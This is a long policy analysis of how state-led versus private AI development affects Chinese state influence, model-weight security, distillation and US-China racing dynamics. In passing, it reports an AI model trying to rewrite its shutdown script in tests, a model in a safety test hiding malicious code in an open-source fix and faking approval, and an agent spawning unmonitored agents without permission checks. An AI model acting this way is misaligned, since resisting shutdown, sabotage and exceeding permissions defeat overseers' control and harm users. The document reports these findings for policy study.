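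Control over computing power may give Beijing more influence over developers than its shareholdings do. The Five-Year Plan proposes government purchase and leasing of computing services, "nationwide integrated monitoring and scheduling of computing power", and feasibility studies for very large AI clusters. A government that allocates scarce chips can favour one training run over another without giving orders about research. Officials have already pressed developers to use Chinese hardware, though in April they had not put the same pressure on training methods, according to the USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly doubled its fundraising target partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, which suggests that it still depends heavily on the market for chips.

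Government contracts also give developers an incentive to build what state customers need. The "AI Plus" policy promotes AI across industry and public services, and the agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has told them to invest in computing and support the policy.

Beijing has less influence over AI funding than it appears to from outside, because local governments have their own plans. More than thirty provincial governments are funding rival AI companies, often in tension with national priorities, according to War on the Rocks. Some have backed companies based in other provinces.

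The Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution requires a branch wherever there are three or more full members, and company law requires firms to provide what the branch needs to operate. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, a formal right that branches in private companies lack. There is little public evidence of what the branches do inside AI developers, so it would be a mistake to ignore them or to assume that they choose training runs.

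### Keeping people and companies in China

The newest controls apply to people and ownership. Since early 2026 the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reports summarized by InternetUA. By late September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. National rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

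These restrictions protect what staff know, including secret training methods. But Bloomberg's reporting suggests they may also prompt ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to stop.

Beijing has also stopped companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to foreigners. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. New rules on overseas deals followed in June, and officials have discussed restricting who may fund domestic AI start-ups, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Bostrom's plan to let rival powers buy shares in each other's developers would be unlikely to work under such rules.

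### Why Beijing steers instead of seizing

An essay in the Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and argues that Beijing doesn't need to seize a developer because it can already get most of what it wants through regulation, contracts and computing power. Seizure would also damage what makes the developers useful, because they depend on elite engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab could fall behind even if it had first claim on the state's chips.

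According to the essay, Beijing would consider harder measures if:

- a developer became strategically indispensable and resisted the state's guidance;
- a model caused a serious safety or political incident;
- a war or acute crisis broke out, for example over Taiwan;
- American or allied labs crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China depended on private firms whose incentives didn't match the state's;
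- the state lost control over computing, for example because developers relied on data centres abroad.

Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and limits on overseas use before any formal takeover.

Events in 2026 mostly fit this thesis. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April came close to meeting the condition about American labs, and Chinese officials were reportedly very worried that Washington would use the model against China. They responded with meetings, travel restrictions and draft export rules, and left the companies' owners in place. But the thesis has the same weakness as soft nationalization, because almost any tightening short of seizure counts as steering. It would count against the thesis if Beijing took over a cooperative developer in peacetime, or if researchers kept leaving and officials tightened the rules anyway.

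### Are the developers already arms of the state?

Many in Washington think this distinction hardly matters, because a Chinese company must do what the Party tells it. The worry has a legal basis in China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. A company has no independent court in which to fight a demand. The military also has an obvious use for AI. The new Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

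US officials have also accused specific Chinese developers of aiding the military. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist for helping to modernize China's military, which the company disputed. In June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and defence industry. Reuters could not verify all of the official's claims.

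The procurement records are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Chinese military researchers have also built a tool on Meta's open-weight Llama model, but that does not mean Meta works for the Chinese army. Better evidence of a working relationship would be a contract with the developer, a version of the model made for the military, or company engineers working inside military units.

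The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex. American developers have been deeply involved in their own country's, through Pentagon contracts, classified models and, according to the essay, Anthropic engineers embedded at the NSA. But Americans know many of these details because a company sued and a judge published the facts. A similar arrangement in China could stay secret for years, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. The public record supports the claim that the Chinese state could demand a great deal from its developers, but doesn't establish that it directs their daily work.

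### What open weights do to a security policy

Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, which limits what a security policy can achieve, because nobody needs to steal a file that is free to download. If a developer publishes a model a month after training it, even perfect security protects the weights for only that month. Only unreleased models, training methods and staff knowledge remain worth guarding, and Beijing's travel and investment rules address the last two.

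Open release also gives up control over how a model is used. The US government got Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but the Chinese government could not switch off a DeepSeek model that people had already downloaded.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several reasons why Beijing has accepted open releases. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. They also help companies that don't have enough chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents' use of open models, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organize online. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a crackdown, but American and British government testers judged recent Chinese models well behind in hacking ability.

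In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping supported open source and also called for guarding against loss of control. Webster reads this as a tension that the government hasn't resolved. The same month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones.

In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. They also seem to cover downloaded weights. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing. By early December there was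 no public sign that Beijing had banned an open release, but developers now appeared to need the state's approval for one.

DeepSeek added its own limits on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | How dangerous the model is in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
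|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as much as the strongest open model, but less than leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as much as leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek will test models without the filters that run on its servers, because a downloaded copy doesn't include them. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

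The L1 threshold is weaker than it looks because it rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. Once one developer releases a dangerous model, the next equally dangerous one can therefore count as L1. The red lines should stop this at some point, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to apply them and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models.

DeepSeek's tiers resemble a proposal from a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May, which an official Supreme People's Court journal summarized. Under that proposal, basic open-source tools would need only a filing, and more advanced ones would face a security review. Developers would either be barred from publishing the most sensitive models or be allowed to offer them only inside China. In DeepSeek's version, the company's own committee decides. If the state adopts something like the experts' proposal, China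 will have a licensing system for open weights.

### What democracies could copy

China's experience suggests that a state can strongly influence frontier developers while owning very little of them. The registry also shows that a country can review many AI services before release and still have a competitive industry. This only weakly supports the American licensing bills, because testing for forbidden answers is much easier than testing for dangerous abilities. A democracy could also buy computing power for research, as the Five-Year Plan proposes, and give developers access in return for safety tests.

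Much of the rest depends on powers that a democracy shouldn't want. Requiring exit permits for engineers' families would violate basic rights, and an American court would almost certainly strike down a rule that made chatbots avoid political topics. Chinese companies also follow informal guidance because they can't safely refuse it. An American official who relied on such guidance would face more refusals and lawsuits, as Hegseth did. A democratic government that wants the same influence therefore has to write more of its demands into law.

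## Which arrangement best protects model weights from theft

Supporters of a state-led project often argue that only a government can protect model weights from another government, while supporters of private development reply that the government can help several companies protect theirs. Both claims depend partly on how a thief would get the weights and how well developers already defend them.

### Routes to theft

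An outsider can break into a developer's network, often by tricking an employee out of a password or by using a flaw in the software. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The first machine a hacker reaches rarely holds the weights, so the hacker uses it to get into others, sometimes over many months.

A foreign agency can gain inside access by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by getting one of its own people hired. AI agents are a newer kind of insider. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on Anthropic's document of the same name, describes an employee's agent working on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these new agents,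 and the company noticed them only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but a spy who took control of such an agent might use it to copy files.

A third way in is through suppliers. Developers rent computers, hire contractors and build on software that outsiders wrote, so an attacker can tamper with a supplier's product and wait for the developer to install it. AI models have tried this by themselves. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and without its normal safeguards. According to the same commentary, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

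Finally, a thief who gets into the building can remove a drive or plug in a small device, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Spies can also pick up signals that machines leak through the air or the power supply. In the extreme case, soldiers can take over the data centre, a risk that matters more when it is abroad.

A developer has to guard all four routes, because strong protection against hackers does nothing to stop a bribed engineer.

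### RAND's 2024 study

RAND listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. It included a route if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret. The experts came from AI companies, the security industry and government. They scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of RAND's five classes of attacker.

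The scores generally apply to attacks on an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. They therefore measure what attackers can do, not the chance that someone will steal from OpenAI or Google this year.

Eight of the 38 attack routes were probably out of reach for criminals and other lesser attackers but feasible for states. A company that prepared only for criminals would have little reason to defend against those eight. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and insider threats, but much less about physical attacks, suppliers and spies. Some thought a developer couldn't protect its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

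RAND thought its scores might be too low, because state hackers often stay hidden for years and several experts said most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check a threat when the attacks are secret, and some of the people describing these attacks also worked for the agencies that would help defend against them.

RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024, partly because the necessary equipment didn't exist. Developers would need new hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing its weights, and they would have to rethink how they built data centres. Some of this could take years. Even help from national security agencies would not guarantee security. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered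 severe breaches.

### What developers had reached by late 2026

In 2024 Belfield thought no AI company met even SL3. Two years later Anthropic said its protections were designed to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. It said no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers.

Among other measures, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. That puts the company somewhere near RAND's SL3, although Anthropic's own scale doesn't match RAND's exactly and SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. Most developers have published less about their security than Anthropic has, so it is hard to say whether theirs is better or worse.

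SL5 requires a network cut off from the internet. In a May 2026 update, now archived in *Previous goals*, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it was more optimistic. It reported that it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to see how much they slowed its staff, and planned to run some models in such environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on physical security.

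In the same roadmap, Anthropic aims to greatly strengthen its internal systems by 1 July 2027. It also says AI might automate the work of large, top-level research teams as early as the start of 2027. If both dates are right, Anthropic could have its most valuable models for several months before its better defences are ready. The July target could also slip, since Anthropic says its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments".

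Specialists outside the company have similar concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Common standards are also at an early stage. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on SL5 requirements for data centres. A government that wanted to impose SL3 in December 2026 would have had material to work with, but it could not simply have ordered every developer to meet SL5 by the following summer.

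Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. Developers are adding computing power from many providers, some less secure than others. Models are also improving faster than defences, so attackers can use them to attempt more difficult break-ins. A central project would face these attacks too, but it could avoid some of the risk of using many providers by training and running its models at fewer sites.

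### Known leaks and thefts

As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed public case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft had happened, because a spy agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know.

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks happened after the developer had shared copies of the weights with outsiders. A central project that sent its models to private companies or allied governments would run the same risk.

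Other known incidents involved information about models or access to them. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their technology. OpenAI had not told the FBI, and the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from The New York Times. A prompt-reporting mandate would have changed that. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said Ding had copied the contents into a note-taking app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's security was among the best in the industry, but it didn't stop an employee with ordinary access from using this simple method.

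Anthropic had two breaches in the spring of 2026. In March, documents about an unreleased model leaked (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*). In April, contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out and said they had not reached the weights.

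These cases suggest that partners, contractors and employees deserve at least as much attention as foreign hackers. But they are a biased sample, because careless insiders are easier to catch than skilled intelligence services.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. Vaults, guards and isolated storage don't prevent this, because the developer's servers are working as intended and each request can look like one from an ordinary customer. The rival still needs chips and a base model of its own, and the copy may be worse than the original at tasks the questions didn't cover.

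In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, as reported by Just Security. An average account did fairly little:

16 million ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

A busy programmer could easily send that many requests in a few months, so the company had to find the pattern across accounts. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions.

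On 8 September, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. According to MeriTalk, the advisory said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

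China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations in the spring and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously (TechRadar). The Chinese regulator reportedly inquired into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, which suggests some officials thought the matter worth checking.

The figures show that the copying was large but not how much the companies gained from it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be less than 1 percent of such a total. They could still matter a lot, because the later stages of training use far less text and shape how a model reasons, writes code and uses tools. The word "core" is therefore plausible for those later stages but less so for a company's research as a whole.

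White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in April that copying campaigns also let foreign companies strip out safeguards and release cheap models that appear to match American ones (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

Developers can check customers' identities, limit how much each account can ask, and make the answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic summarizes its models' private reasoning before showing it to users. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the main model writes between steps of a task. When the company tested these defences by training other models on the altered text, those models gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking than before, but the results for biology were mixed. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic described the defences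 as "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to get around them.

Better defences against distillation may make theft more attractive, because a rival who can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to steal its weights. A government that helps companies block distillation should therefore strengthen their other security at the same time.

Who owns a model makes little difference to the risk of distillation. A state-led project that sold access to its models would have the same problem as OpenAI, while one that kept them for government use would largely avoid it. Withholding the best models from the public would be a large sacrifice for this protection, and it is a separate decision from putting the government in charge.

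### One target or several

The simplest argument for a central project is that it would give thieves fewer targets. Four developers each have their own network, suppliers and staff, and China needs to find only one weak point among them. Hadshar and Davidson accept in a Forethought note that, all else being equal, a single project would probably have stronger security. It would have more money than any one company and would work closely with the government's best security specialists. Intelligence agencies could monitor foreign services for signs of an attack, and the project could refuse to hire anyone who failed a security clearance.

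But a single project would also be a more valuable target. If it held the country's only frontier models, a successful thief would get them all, and China might try much harder to steal them. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading state costs up to $10 million, while a top-priority one costs up to $1 billion. Announcing a national project might lead a rival to switch from a standard operation to a top-priority one. The attacks might also start earlier, before the project had finished its defences.

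A merger reduces the number of separate security systems, but not necessarily the number of people and buildings to defend, which depends on the size of the project. If a merged project employed as many people as the four companies together, a foreign agency would have just as many people to bribe. If the project expanded further to beat China, the agency would have more. Aschenbrenner's plan for a few hundred closely watched researchers would help, but technicians, cleaners, builders and suppliers would still need access to the site.

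Hadshar and Davidson argue that a central project would probably put the weights out of reach of more criminals and smaller states, since few of them could defeat its defences and many wouldn't have much more reason to try than before. China has the skill to try anyway, and the project would give it a stronger reason to. Centralization is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China, although its supporters usually stress the second aim.

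They also reply that the government could strengthen security at several projects. It could supply the protection itself, or set a high standard and let the companies pay to meet it. Companies might do so willingly if they expected enormous profits from AGI. Research on better security could lower the cost for all of them. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists steps the government could take to help private labs reach SL5. One is to have NSA and CISA specialists develop better ways to audit software, since a leading lab may depend on billions of lines of code. The government would do much of this work once and share the results.

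This reply is strongest for software, hardware and intelligence about attackers, which several companies can use at little extra cost. It is weaker for guards, clearances and experienced security staff, because every additional site needs more of them. The government would also have to make sure the weakest developer met the standard.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows that a state can concentrate its most secret work and still fail to protect it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to let people know only what they needed for their jobs. At Los Alamos, the army censored the mail and watched some scientists. Even so, at least four people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer.

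The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. Fuchs confessed five months later. Prosecutors never charged Hall, and the public learned about Seborer only in 2019. If thefts from an AI project took as long to discover, officials could spend years believing they had a lead that no longer existed.

Hall was 19 when he contacted the Soviets, and later said he had feared a US monopoly on the bomb. Someone working on superintelligence might have the same fear about a single national project, and vetting for debt or foreign contacts wouldn't necessarily detect it. Such a person would have less reason to leak the weights if several companies were competing. But Hall was worried about one country's power, and competition among private American companies would not remove that concern.

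The history gives no reason to prefer private contractors either. Julius Rosenberg, who recruited his brother-in-law Greenglass, also ran a group of spies in the American electronics industry. During the war he gave the Soviets a working proximity fuse from Emerson Radio, which explodes a shell near its target. Soviet intelligence therefore succeeded against both a central project and ordinary defence firms, in each case with the help of insiders.

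Klaus Fuchs's spying on the Manhattan Project is an imperfect analogy for the theft of model weights. Fuchs could carry important facts about the bomb in his head, whereas nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers. Strict limits on copying would have done little to stop him, but they could stop an AI engineer from taking the weights. The Manhattan Project is a better guide to how a central project might lose its training methods than to how it might lose its weights.

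### A worked example

This example is illustrative, and its percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real risk. Suppose four projects each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, and that a theft from one has no effect on the chance of a theft from another. The chance that at least one project is robbed is 1 minus the chance that all four escape:

1 − 0.9^4 = 34%

If the four merge and the risk to the combined project is still 10 percent, the merger makes a theft much less likely. The single project is safer unless concentration raises its own risk above 34 percent. Now suppose the government helps all four to reduce their risk to 3 percent:

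1 − 0.97^4 = 11%

Hardening the four projects cuts the total risk by about two-thirds and brings it close to that of one project with the original defences. But a fair comparison gives the central project the same help:

| Arrangement | Yearly risk to each project | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Four projects, original security | 10% | 34% |
| One project, original security | 10% | 10% |
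| Four projects, hardened | 3% | 11% |
| One project, hardened, no extra attacks | 3% | 3% |

If security is equal, a single project becomes the worse choice only once concentrating development in it makes a theft roughly three and a half to four times as likely. Concentration could have that effect if it turned a standard intelligence operation into a top-priority one. That is much less likely if China would give top priority to stealing from the leading companies anyway, as it might once it believed that superintelligence was close.

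The result also depends on the assumption that thefts from the four projects are independent. But the projects may use the same cloud software, and one zero-day might let a hacker into all of them. If hackers always stole from all four or from none, the chance of a theft with the original security would be 10 percent, the same as for one project.

It also matters whether every theft does equal damage. If only the best model is worth stealing, the other three projects add little to the risk, and merging them into the leading project reduces it very little. If all four have models that could help a terrorist build a weapon, any theft is a disaster, and the relevant figure is the 34 percent chance of at least one theft.

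The hardening assumption is the most important one for policy. Suppose three developers reach 3 percent but the fourth is careless and has a 20 percent risk:

1 − (0.97^3 × 0.8) = 27%

One developer with weak security removes most of the benefit of the others' precautions, so a security mandate with real inspections could protect model weights much better than voluntary promises, even if most companies keep theirs. The risk also grows over time. If each of four projects has a 3 percent risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft over three years is 31 percent.

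A well-run central project that served no outside customers would probably protect model weights from theft best, because it could keep them at one isolated site and give very few people access. Most of that advantage comes from isolation, which a hybrid could also require for each company's unreleased models. Self-governance under a strict mandate could protect weights nearly as well if the state supplied enough help and punished the developer with the weakest security. Private development without a mandate does worst, because each company decides how much to spend on guarding against a danger that falls largely on others.

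### What secrecy costs

Stricter security makes research slower, especially when it has to cover training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways for methods to leak and based their defence on Groves's principle of compartmentalization. At their two highest security levels, a developer might have to use shielded rooms, have the government vet its staff, and limit researchers' travel and conversations.

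The methods are valuable enough to make this tempting. From 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of improvements would need only an eighth of the computing power:

24 ÷ 8 = 3 halvings, and (1/2)^3 = 1/8

A developer could aim for SL4 security for its weights and a much lower level for methods that competitors will probably discover soon anyway.

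At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. Feynman got permission to tell them. By his account, the group had solved three problems in nine months before learning the purpose, and solved nine in three months afterward because its members started inventing better ways to work. The account may be exaggerated, but it shows why a researcher who sees only one part of a training run may miss an obvious improvement.

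That researcher may also miss a danger. Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, who hadn't been told about the risk of an accidental chain reaction, were storing material in unsafe amounts. Los Alamos had to insist that they learn enough to handle it safely. An AI safety team that can't see how another team trained a model could make a similar mistake.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's claims. Anthropic's August report lists ten measures that protect its weights, but the public version redacts caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. The company says it redacts details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. It shares its full security roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern it. The redactions are a sensible precaution, but they could also hide an embarrassing weakness.

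Controlled access can solve part of the problem. Earlier in 2026, a staff member at the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company fixed. Inspectors with a security mandate could test weight protection in the same way, with the authority to demand repairs and without publishing details that would help thieves. In a state-led project, however, the government would also decide which inspectors and legislators had the clearances to examine its own work.

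## Which arrangement does most to restrain competition between states

Security that keeps spies out of an AI project also keeps foreign governments from learning what the project is for. A government that can't tell may assume the worst and speed up its own work. The race could become less frantic if there were fewer or friendlier competitors, if the leader were far enough ahead to take time for safety, if mutual threats held competitors back, or if they made an agreement that each side could check.

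### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

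A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by reducing safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

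Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays, and the other team reasons the same way. They stop when the gain equals the cost:

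0.01 × s = 0.01 × 1/2, so s = 0.5

Half of all such races end in disaster. The general formula for this case is s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. The paper has separate formulas for better-informed teams, and with µ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
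| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The race is also safer when teams are less hostile to each other.

Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for proposals that developers publish their progress, as OpenAI did in November. It isn't an argument against inspecting safety measures, because the model doesn't include inspectors and the danger comes from information about capability.

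A state-led project would reduce the number of teams by merging the American ones. But in the first column of the table, the risk depends on e × n, so a merger that halved the number of teams would not reduce the risk if it also doubled their enmity. The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but OpenAI would presumably rather lose to Anthropic than to a Chinese state project, so a merger would remove the milder rivalries and leave the most hostile one. Because the model leaves out war, theft and regulation, and nobody knows the real values of e and µ, it is useful for showing which way each factor pushes the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts.

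### How theft cancels a lead

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. Aschenbrenner uses the same idea, without the mathematics, to argue for racing. He says the United States should get well ahead of China, then "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe.

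Suppose an American project is 12 months ahead and needs six months of extra safety work before its next training run:

12 − 6 = 6 months of lead left

Now suppose Chinese agents copy the model's weights just as the pause begins, and China needs two months to get the copy running well. The lead is then two months:

2 − 6 = −4 months

If China doesn't pause too, the Americans will be four months behind China when they finish their safety work. They could shorten the work to less than two months or trust China to wait, but only if they knew about the theft.

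Stolen training methods would erode the American lead more slowly. If they let China work one and a half times as fast, it would make nine months of progress at its previous pace during the six-month pause, and the American lead would shrink to three months. The lead argument therefore depends heavily on security, and a central project's security advantage depends on how much harder China would try to steal from it.

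Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, that it would later accept American safety terms or lose a war that did an acceptable amount of damage, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of this last intention in the Trump administration, although its task force did ask in October for a report on control of the models. A government with a lead has time to be careful, but one that values winning above everything may use that time to get further ahead.

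### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make a race extremely dangerous.

An American project that might one day disable China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's survival. If China can spy on the project, it can keep up, and the United States gains little. If security stops the spying, China has more reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

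They see three ways for the United States to escape this trap, none of them attractive. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres and power use would be hard to conceal. Or China might believe it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety.

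Supporters of racing often reply that it is unavoidable because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. This table uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each pair:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
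|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 for holding back and only 2 for racing. If China races, the United States does better by racing too. Both restraint and racing are therefore stable, and the problem is to give each side enough confidence in the other. Changing one number, the payoff for racing alone, turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

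| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing in either column, and so does China.

The payoffs also determine how much trust each side needs. Let p be the chance that China holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better if:

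10p > p + 1, or p > 1/9

An 11 percent chance that China will hold back is enough for the United States to hold back too. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure, and if it were 12, even certainty would not be enough.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a country gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think it gains little, because the winner might have to fight a war first, lose control of the AI, or lose its own democracy to whoever ran the project. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could win safely and would gain enormously. Whichever view is correct, one government that expects the larger gain is enough to start a race.

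Katzke and Futerman accept that a frightened government might build superintelligence even at great risk. In their example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that convinced them the chance of China building it was below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

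The argument is strongest against a state-led project whose stated aim is to win, like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. But private ownership gives Beijing limited reassurance. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials could reasonably worry about a company that had this aim and whose users included the NSA, even if no government owned any of it.

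### Deterrence by sabotage

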